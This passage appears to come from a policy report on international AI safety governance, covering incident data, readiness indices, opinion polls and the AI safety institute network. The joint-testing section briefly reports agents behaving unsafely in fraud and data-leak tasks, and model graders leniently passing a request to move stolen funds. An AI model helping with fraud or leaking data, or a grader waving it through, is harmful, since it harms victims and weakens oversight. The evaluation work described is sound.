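The database was less likely to contain any incident from a country in the year after that country's online services improved. The estimated coefficient is -1.004 (standard error 0.498), so a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. With only ten countries, the 95 percent range runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of about one point, so chance alone could explain the result.

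The sample is also effectively smaller than its 80 combinations of country and year, because the United Nations updates the index only every two years, so each country contributes roughly four separate scores. An alternative calculation produces a statistically significant result in the same direction, but it uses only six countries because it has to leave out any country that had incidents every year or never had one.

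Niu found no such relationship with the number of recorded incidents per million people (coefficient -0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu concludes that digital administration may reduce public controversies without making countries safer, because a capable bureaucracy handles complaints and errors internally.

However, Niu accepts that the data can't rule out the more favorable explanation that capable governments prevent failures or fix them early. A government that solves its problems and one that conceals them can leave the same public record, which Niu calls "observational equivalence". For example, if a country had 10 AI failures a year and each had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, an average of one a year would become public. Halving either the number of failures or the chance that each becomes public would lower that average to 0.5.

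| | Failures in a year | Chance that each becomes public | Chance that at least one is recorded | Average number recorded when any are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Safer | 5 | 10% | 41% | 1.2 |
| Quieter | 10 | 5% | 40% | 1.2 |

People in the country that discloses less suffer twice as many failures as people in the safer country, but a researcher who saw only the public record could hardly tell the two countries apart.

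The example also casts doubt on Niu's view that the lack of any effect on the incident rate is a sign that failures are being hidden rather than prevented. In the example, the average number of recorded incidents per year halves, from 1 to 0.5, whether failures are hidden or prevented. Neither explanation would therefore lead us to expect a lower chance of any incident alongside an unchanged rate, and this pattern may just reflect sparse data. Niu describes the rate as applying only once an incident has come to light, but the calculation uses the same 80 country-years as the one for the chance of any incident, so it seems to include years with no incidents.

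The index may also have little to do with AI. A government can offer excellent online tax returns without having anyone who understands a language model. Many AI failures happen inside companies, and a ministry's digital services seem unlikely to reduce the number reported in the news. Niu's explanation is more plausible for failures in the government's own systems.

Niu gives two examples of such failures, both from countries with very good digital administration. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts were wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards led to systematic errors that the authorities were slow to correct. In both countries, harm built up for a long time while the public paid little attention.

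The Australian and Dutch cases show that a capable state can have a clean record while its systems are hurting people. They don't show how often this happens, because failures that stay hidden can't be included. The facts came out through a royal commission in Australia and a parliamentary inquiry in the Netherlands, which are also forms of state capacity. A country may be good at processing cases and bad at hearing complaints, or the reverse, which is a reason to be wary of any single measure of capacity.

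The result may also depend on the choice of database. Schwab and colleagues cite 233 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, the source Niu used, while the World Internet Conference's 2025 report gives a figure of over 7,900. The two figures must cover very different things.

To tell safer countries from quieter ones, researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on publicity. Auditors could, for instance, count the mistakes in a random sample of automated decisions from each country. In the invented example, auditors would find about twice as many mistakes in the quieter country as in the safer one, even though the two countries' public records look the same.

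### A test from the pandemic

COVID-19 provides a better test than anything available for AI of whether readiness scores predict how well countries cope. Experts had rated countries' preparedness before the virus appeared, the virus then spread almost everywhere, and researchers could estimate infections and deaths fairly consistently.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, compares 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It includes two well-known measures of preparedness, the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index. Neither was associated with infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after the researchers standardised these two outcomes to make countries comparable. Countries with more health-care capacity did no better on either outcome.

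Higher trust in government and higher trust between people were both associated with fewer infections, in the first ten months and over the whole period. These results held up in nearly all of the researchers' checks. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if every country had been at least as trusting as Denmark, which ranks higher than about three-quarters of countries. If the relationship is causal, that much trust in government might have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9 percent (plausible range 5.7 to 17.8 percent), and that much trust between people might have reduced them by 40.3 percent (24.3 to 51.4 percent).

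Trusting societies differ from others in many ways, which makes it hard to attribute their outcomes to trust. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* provides some support for an effect of trust from within a single country. It found that higher trust went with lower COVID-19 mortality, using surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic can't have caused the differences in trust. The paper suggests that people's failure to follow public health measures, combined with income inequality, could explain the pattern. If so, inequality may account for some of what looks like an effect of trust.

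These findings concern trust within countries, so they don't support the claim about trust between countries. The studies also don't measure whether people trust their governments to regulate AI, which would require opinion polls.

The findings count against preparedness scores more than against capacity itself. The scores may have measured the wrong things. Leaders may also have lacked the political will to follow good plans. Or outcomes may have depended mostly on people's willingness to stay at home, which no health ministry can fully control.

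Countries with more corruption had more infections, which suggests that the quality of government mattered. Corruption reflects how officials behave, whereas preparedness scores depend more on a country's plans and facilities. A government's score might therefore not have shown whether it had the right kind of capacity.

How well the comparison with pandemics applies to AI depends on the danger. A regulator that wants to stop a risky training run has to influence only a few companies, so trust among citizens matters little. Voice-cloning fraud is more like a pandemic, because the authorities need people to heed warnings and report scams. Public trust might make the same regulator more effective against such fraud.

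### What readiness indices miss

AI-readiness indexes also disagree with one another. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven leading indexes that found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 percent. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, the scores on one index account for about 11 to 22 percent of the variation in another. Two researchers studying whether readiness makes countries safer could easily get different answers because they used different indexes.

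Albayaydh and Flechais focus mainly on cybersecurity, where such scores have a longer history. The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations rates countries on five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". Assessors have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and donors use the results to help decide what to fund. Assessors base their ratings mostly on workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, who can describe the country's institutions but may know much less about who those institutions reach. A government can earn a good rating for public awareness by running a campaign, even if few people saw or understood it.

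The main example is a household in Jordan, a country with a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. A domestic worker there may not know that the living room camera streams to someone's phone. If she found out and objected, she might not know of any authority that would take her complaint. A separate study in China interviewed 26 migrant domestic workers and five agency staff, and found that the workers couldn't in practice use the data protection law that nominally covered them.

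The World Internet Conference's assessment has the same weakness. A country gets credit for having a complaints channel that covers AI, even if nobody uses it. The assessment is better in other respects, because several of its top ratings require evidence that officials have acted, and these are often the ratings that few countries achieve.

The critique applies less well to frontier AI. Surveillance and fraud harm people at home, so it makes sense to ask what protection reaches them there. But a household survey would not show whether a regulator could stop a dangerous model. The last step in checking that is to see whether an inspector's findings change what developers do inside the company.

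In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. They consider all of a government's relevant policies together, because a detailed voluntary guide may explain a practice better than a law does but carry no penalty for ignoring it. They state that they assess only documents, and that their scores don't estimate whether enforcement succeeds or what the policies achieve.

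Official documents also make it hard to separate capacity from political will. In January 2025, a new American administration revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal work on AI safety. A score based on official policy would have dropped at once, although the country's expertise had not changed. Such a score can also overstate capacity when a government keeps an ambitious law in force but makes little effort to apply it.

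The World Internet Conference explicitly combines "willingness to govern" and "implementation capacity" in one indicator. It assesses them using evidence such as budgets, internal rules and whether the government corrects problems that auditors find. Only seven of the 24 countries reach the top two tiers. The rating alone doesn't show whether each of the others lacks capacity or willingness.

Country comparisons can also overlook staffing. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) points out that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to exercise them. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank for the United States, China and France. These indicators describe resources and formal arrangements fairly well, but largely do not measure whether institutions correct their mistakes.

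Tran would instead look at whether evidence of a problem reaches a body with the authority to demand a response, and whether a correction follows. For AI, a researcher could choose one type of failure, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, and record when the first complaint arrived in each of several countries, when a regulator learned of it, and when the company changed the product. A country with modest laws and a quick regulator might do better on this test than one with stronger laws. The main obstacle is a shortage of records, since most of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

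## Surveys of trust in governments to regulate AI

Public trust may help a regulator fight AI-enabled fraud at home, but its effect on cooperation between countries is less clear. The claim that international trust shapes cooperation is about governments' beliefs, so opinion polls are relevant to it only if governments share their citizens' views or feel bound by them.

### The Pew survey of 25 countries

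*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between January and April 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults in the United States and 28,333 in 24 other countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "none at all" or "not sure". For each answer, the table gives the median, which is the middle figure when the 25 countries are ranked.

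| Regulator | A lot of trust or some | Not too much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44 percent trusting their country to do so and 47 percent distrusting it. Trust was higher among Republicans and people who lean Republican (54 percent) than among Democrats and people who lean Democratic (36 percent).

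Pew found that Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI (43 percent) about as much as they trusted their own country, but only 13 percent trusted China. People in many allied countries had little confidence in the United States. Only 33 percent of both Canadians and Germans and 21 percent of the French trusted it to regulate AI, although 58 percent of South Koreans did. Pew did not survey people in China.

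### Sympathy or judgement

In all 24 other countries, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57 percent of those with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Overall, 23 percent of Turks trusted it, which implies that about a quarter had a favourable view. If half did, and trust within each group stayed the same, overall trust would rise to about 35 percent without any change in how the United States regulates AI.

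Trust also varied with political loyalty. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's ability to regulate AI. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent on the left. Both groups were judging the same regulators, so a difference in competence can't explain the gap, but they may disagree about what effective regulation is. Someone who wants light rules could reasonably think a government regulates well when it leaves companies alone.

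The Indian result is especially hard to read as a judgement of capacity. Only 46 percent of Indians said they had heard even a little about AI, yet 89 percent trusted their country to regulate it. At least 43 percent therefore expressed trust without saying they had heard of AI.

General sympathy with one's own country doesn't fully explain which governments people trust to regulate AI. In Nigeria, 79 percent trusted the United States and 79 percent trusted China, but only 46 percent trusted Nigeria. Nigerians may have concluded that countries with large AI industries are better able to regulate them, or they may just think poorly of their own government.

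People don't always trust the country they consider most advanced. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China was not the most trusted. The poll was about AI itself rather than its regulation.

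### Whether trust follows readiness

Citizens' trust in their own country to regulate AI does not seem to reflect how well prepared its government is. The World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment found high-income countries better prepared overall, but median trust in the Pew survey is almost the same across the 16 high-income countries (55 percent) and the nine middle-income ones (54 percent). India, which belongs to the poorest group in that assessment, has the highest trust of any country surveyed.

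The nine European Union members in the survey are subject to the same AI law, yet the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI ranges from 22 percent in Greece to 70 percent in Germany. National authorities do some of the enforcement, so differences in enforcement could explain part of the gap, but it probably has more to do with how Greeks and Germans regard their governments in general.

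Pew's results can also be compared with an index of countries' strength in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, list which of seven countries are in the top ten of Tortoise Media's Global AI Index. Pew surveyed six of those seven countries.

| Country | In the top ten for AI? | Trust in own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 89% |
| Germany | Yes | 70% |
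| South Africa | No | 64% |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 57% |
| United States | Yes | 44% |
| Brazil | No | 36% |

Average trust is 65 percent in the four top-ten countries and 50 percent in the other two, but excluding India lowers the first average to 57 percent. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, and a country with a strong AI industry does not necessarily have a strong regulator. Still, none of these comparisons gives much reason to use public trust as a measure of governance capacity.

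### What Americans want to do about China

American polls from 2026 show strong support for regulating AI and more mixed feelings about competing with China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to El Balad's Arabic-language report on the same poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, but 69 percent also thought it important to keep competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that only 22 percent considered it unimportant for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

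Survey answers on AI regulation depend on how pollsters describe the choice. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead as a result.

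Support was much higher when pollsters offered cooperation as the alternative to racing. In September, YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between working with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as fast as possible. According to *民意反差*, a Chinese-language news report by 余, 85 percent chose working with China. The choice as reported doesn't mention that China might cheat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, commissioned the poll with ReThink Media.

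An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential agreements to limit AI development. This question is much closer than Pew's to the kind of trust said to shape international cooperation, because it concerns a promise between states. However, it still measures the beliefs of citizens rather than governments, and naming the Communist Party may have lowered the trust that respondents reported.

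If 85 percent of people favour working with China and 74 percent of the same people distrust its promises, at least 59 percent must hold both views. This figure is only an illustration, because the two polls are from different years and sampled different groups. But it suggests much of the American public would accept some cooperation with a government it doesn't trust. "Working with China" could mean anything from exchanging advice to a pause, and support for a pause might be lower.

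*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports on parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Those who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of organisations and governments, including the rival's. Li suggests that stressing shared benefits might narrow the gap in trust, but the surveys can't show that such messages would work, because people who are more trusting in general may also view AI and international cooperation more favourably.

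An international body might be more acceptable than a rival government. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). "None of the above" was the most common answer, but more than half of those who picked another option chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14 percent, but had no significant effect on support for a multinational partnership. The multinational option didn't name any members, so some respondents may have imagined a group of allies.

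### Experiments on the terms of agreements

A conjoint experiment can show which part of a proposal people like, which an ordinary poll can't do. Participants see pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, and choose one from each pair. If proposals with a certain feature win more often, the feature itself must be increasing support.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, used this method in 2024 with 45,135 people in the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India. Their proposals for a global agreement varied in four ways:

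- how many countries took part, from 40 to 160
- who led the drafting: the United States, China, the European Union, the United Nations, or India and Brazil together
- whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent
- which AI problem the agreement covered

In preliminary results, people preferred wide participation, leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement. Who leads therefore affects support, at least when a more neutral body is an option. But people do not necessarily fear that a country that helps write an agreement will break it. Enforcement is also different from verification, so support for one may not mean support for the other.

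Lundgren and Tallberg's main study was a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, which varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

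That smaller preference came from respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive positions. If so, the obstacle is partly national interest, which greater trust might not remove. Trust in government had no significant association with support for regulating AI, so people who distrust their government may want rules as much as those who trust it.

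Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74 percent of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support had been 81 percent in 2024. Because the proposal combined the ban with the agency, the result doesn't show how much support the agency added.

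None of these studies isolates the effect of verification. A direct test would describe the same US–China pause to all respondents and randomly vary whether inspectors could check it. If inspections greatly increased support even among people who distrust China, the public would be treating them as a substitute for trust.

### From public opinion to government policy

Voters can limit what negotiators can promise. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. An agreement with China would therefore need support from both parties. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October survey in which about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to consider competition with China important.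 Yet in the NTI poll, roughly three-quarters of Republicans supported cooperation.

Public distrust could also improve an agreement. An American negotiator who says that the Senate will reject an agreement without inspections is more believable if voters clearly distrust China. But the same distrust could block an agreement whose inspections satisfied experts but were too technical to reassure the public.

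Voters can only exert such pressure if they are paying attention. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 42 percent of Americans were following news about relations with China at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy. Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent because broad public support for limits did not prevent the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that the vast majority of Americans support limits on nuclear weapons, but few know much about the treaty's expiry.

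The American government's position on AI also differs from public opinion. In the October survey, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, while President Trump opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

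Leaders can also influence voters. Supporters of the governing party tend to trust their country more to regulate AI, so a president who signed an agreement might persuade many of them to support it. A president who opposed one could stir up fear of China. When America's New Majority Project asked people to consider the threat of Chinese leadership in AI, the share who wanted the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33 percent.

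Officials and the public have different reasons for trusting or distrusting foreign governments. Officials see intelligence reports, deal with the same foreign counterparts for years, and have to judge a particular promise rather than a whole country. They could be more trusting than the public if a counterpart has been reliable, or less trusting if they know of violations that the public doesn't. They also face blame for trusting the wrong government, which gives them a reason for caution that survey respondents don't have.

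Educated or wealthy citizens are a poor substitute for officials in surveys. The "elite" group in Lundgren and Tallberg's study consists of highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. They put less weight on safety than other respondents, but their views on national and international rules were not significantly different. The Jamestown Foundation reports that students at elite Chinese universities lean towards thinking that safe AI requires cooperation between the United States and China, although about 26 percent expect AI to develop safely regardless. Some of these students may later become officials, but they don't yet have officials' information or responsibilities.

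A government can trust an ally more than its public does. Only 30 percent of Australians trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 67 percent do not, yet the Australian government has shared some of its most sensitive intelligence with the US government for decades.

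## The record of cooperation among partner governments

Distrust alone is unlikely to keep the United States from cooperating on AI safety with allies as close as Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expected the deepest cooperation on AI to come from alliances like these, because broader groups have less in common. If cooperation mainly needs trust, partner governments should by now be doing much more than exchanging methods.

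### From Seoul to a new name

The best record of what partner governments have done comes from a network of AI safety institutes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which announced a "shared ambition" to create the network. The statement did not commit governments to any action. They would try to make their testing methods compatible, and further steps "may include" sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents.

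The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), they planned to work on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They would share results "as appropriate", which let each institute decide what to share with its partners.

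Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A few months later, the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that CAISI also took on the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is awkward for CAISI because its partners in the network include the European Union, whose AI law the American government has lobbied against.

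The network of AI safety institutes has continued despite the change in political mood. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reports that members meeting in Canada in July 2025 agreed to keep working together, although some blocked a proposal to rename the network. Members accepted a new name that December. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and Britain as coordinator.

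### One model, three sets of scores

The members' main joint activity is testing. In October and November 2024, just before the network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They chose three public tests: school maths problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model invents answers, and a test of the model's abilities in fourteen languages. Their experts met every week, and each team recorded its settings so that the others could compare them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

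| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Maths, after the teams compared their work | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's score was more than six points below the American one. The teams shared their code and the model's answers and traced the gap to two settings: the limit on answer length and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. If a limit cuts the model off just before it states its answer, a correct solution counts as wrong. Once the teams had aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

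The gaps on the reading test came from deliberate choices, not mistakes. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, while the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, which produced a score more than nine points above the British one. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

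Differences of this size would complicate mutual recognition. If a law required a model to score at least 80 on the reading test before a company could sell it, Llama would pass in the United States and fail in Britain and Singapore. A government that accepted foreign certificates would also be accepting the foreign tester's choices about how to run the test, so partners would have to agree on a procedure beforehand, however much they trusted each other.

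The pilot required little trust. The model was open, so no company risked exposing its secrets, and the institutes acknowledged that two of the tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. But the teams did have to show one another their code, including the parts that didn't work. If they hadn't, they could easily have mistaken Singapore's first score for a real finding.

Later exercises involved more members and harder questions. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, which tested AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on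 fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks. One model behaved safely in about 46 percent of cases on average and the other in about 23 percent.

The institutes also had two other models grade the same behaviour. Depending on the language and the grader, the models disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, and they were usually more lenient. In one task, the models wrongly graded a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human graders also disagreed with one another. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without first removing the name. Two regulators could run the same test correctly and still reach different verdicts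 on such a question. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) have since run their own test of how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use.

### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the network published what its members had agreed about automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, and match the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best or everyday performance. They should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, state the main findings in plain language, estimate uncertainty, and consider different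 languages and cultures.

Several of these points address problems from the pilot. Full descriptions would have exposed the settings that lowered Singapore's score, and a stated purpose would have explained the gap on the reading test. But all eight concern how to run and report a test, and none specifies what result would make a model too dangerous to release. The members also left five questions open, including how much evaluators should disclose when their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

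In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives independent evaluators practical advice on choosing and running existing tests. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't (such as making a weapon), or how to interpret results, and it gives no detailed advice on agents. A government worried about catastrophic misuse would want guidance on these subjects.

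Some of these gaps will probably close. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention next. It also describes a paper in which Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as test questions on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. That exception is sensible, but it will make the most important tests the hardest for partners to compare.

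### What has not followed

In 2024, when the network was new, *Safer together*, an essay from the research group The Future Society, suggested that a model tested by one institute could gain credibility with all of them, and that the network could organise a rapid response when an AI system failed. Neither has happened in public. The network's founding statements and its guide don't oblige any member to accept another's results, test a model before its release or report an incident. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council wrote that AI incidents were still being reported inconsistently, "if at all".

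The institutes may exchange warnings in private, in which case the public record understates their cooperation. Formal measures can also overstate it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, found that twice as many had stable arrangements for joining international bodies as for sharing risk information. Its measure of mutual recognition includes whether a country belongs to general accreditation agreements, under which countries accept one another's certified laboratories for all kinds of products. A country can therefore get some credit for mutual recognition even if it has never accepted a foreign test of an AI model.

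Unequal capacity is one possible reason for the lack of progress. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, noted in 2024 that public institutes compete for engineers with very well-funded companies, and that not every country can evaluate the latest systems. Britain opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent. The joint tests provide some evidence of unequal capacity, since a few institutes ran most of the experiments while others translated tasks and graded answers. But weak partners can't explain why the United States and Britain, which have two of the strongest institutes in the world, haven't announced mutual recognition with each other either.

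Legal mandates explain more, because mutual recognition lets a company use a foreign certificate in place of a test it would otherwise have to take, and most members don't require any test. Schwab and colleagues found that, among twenty middle powers, only the European Union and South Korea had binding rules requiring developers to evaluate their models. The American government also relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order lets companies give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, but rules out compulsory licensing.

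Weak mandates also limit what institutes can share. The European Union's AI Office has a legal right to information from developers, while the British institute sees a company's model only if the company agrees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the British arrangements assume cooperation and make no provision for a company that refuses. Such an institute has good reason to be careful about sharing what it learns, because a company that read about its model's weaknesses in a foreign government's report might not cooperate again.

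Political will has clearly weakened. In 2023 the G7 produced a detailed code of conduct for AI developers, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". This summer the European Union also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Kraus attributes much of the shift to the Trump administration but notes that the shift began earlier. France, for instance, had turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI by late 2023, after the French company Mistral emerged as a contender.

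*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. The United States was missing from the participant lists for the second and third exercises. But one of the third exercise's two sets of cybersecurity tests used software written by CAISI, which is part of the American standards agency NIST. The network's guide also draws heavily on an American document. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* shows that the agency was still publishing the network's work in 2026. The United States seems to have become a less active member without leaving.

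A loss of will can't explain everything, because the Seoul statement was just as loose when the more enthusiastic Biden administration signed it. Weak mandates best explain why there is no mutual recognition or binding duties, and they mostly reflect a lack of will, since legislatures could strengthen them. Capacity has more influence on who does the work. The European Union and South Korea offer a test of this explanation. Both require evaluations, so they should be among the first to recognise each other's results. If they don't, something other than mandates must be preventing it.

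Distrust doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though it may be growing. In June 2026 the American government held up the release of an Anthropic model, and several of its partners have since sought assurances that they won't lose access to American AI. At a meeting in Ottawa that month, a policy advocate said that employees of leading AI companies doubted whether Washington was a "good-faith actor", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The institutes still met in Seoul in July and finished their guide. The Canadian and Korean institutes signed a cooperation agreement, as Khan (2026) reports in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*. Technical cooperation evidently continues despite a good deal of political friction. This fits the idea that exchanging methods requires little trust, but it doesn't support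 the idea that trust is enough for the higher levels of cooperation.

### How aviation turns capacity into trust

Governments have solved a similar problem in aviation. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the other's requirements meet minimum international standards. To do this safely, countries need to know whether foreign authorities enforce their rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, therefore audits national authorities to see whether they have adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for fixing safety problems.

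The agency can't ground an airline, so the penalties come from other governments. The American aviation regulator assesses whether foreign regulators meet the international standards and gives a lower rating to those that don't. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. Mexico regained the higher rating in September 2023. Because the rating applied to the Mexican regulator, the restrictions affected even well-run Mexican airlines, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator.

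American officials can't watch every repair in a Mexican hangar, so they examine the authority that supervises the repairs and then rely on its judgement. This is trust in the sense used here, because it goes beyond what the officials can check. But it rests on evidence that the other government is competent, so a country can earn trust by building capacity.

A shared auditor also saves work. If ten countries each examined the other nine, they would need 90 assessments. An international body could do the same job with ten, as long as all ten countries trusted its findings.

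### Certifying countries for AI

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a comparable system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulation met agreed minimum standards. National regulators, rather than international inspectors, would deal with the companies. The scheme would leave out military AI, on which Trager and colleagues expected slower progress.

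Countries would have three incentives to take part. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. After some warning, a country would also have to put these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

The last condition addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each government would rather let the others bear the cost. A country that would gain 3 from trading with an uncertified neighbour, but lose 10 if other members stopped trading with it in response, will enforce the ban even though it would prefer not to. Governments could avoid enforcing the ban only by agreeing to ignore it together, so the difficulty of acting collectively now helps enforcement.

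Poorer countries could join cheaply, because the organisation would offer to monitor companies for governments that couldn't do it themselves. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later. A small group is easier to assemble, but the threat of exclusion is stronger when the members' combined market is larger.

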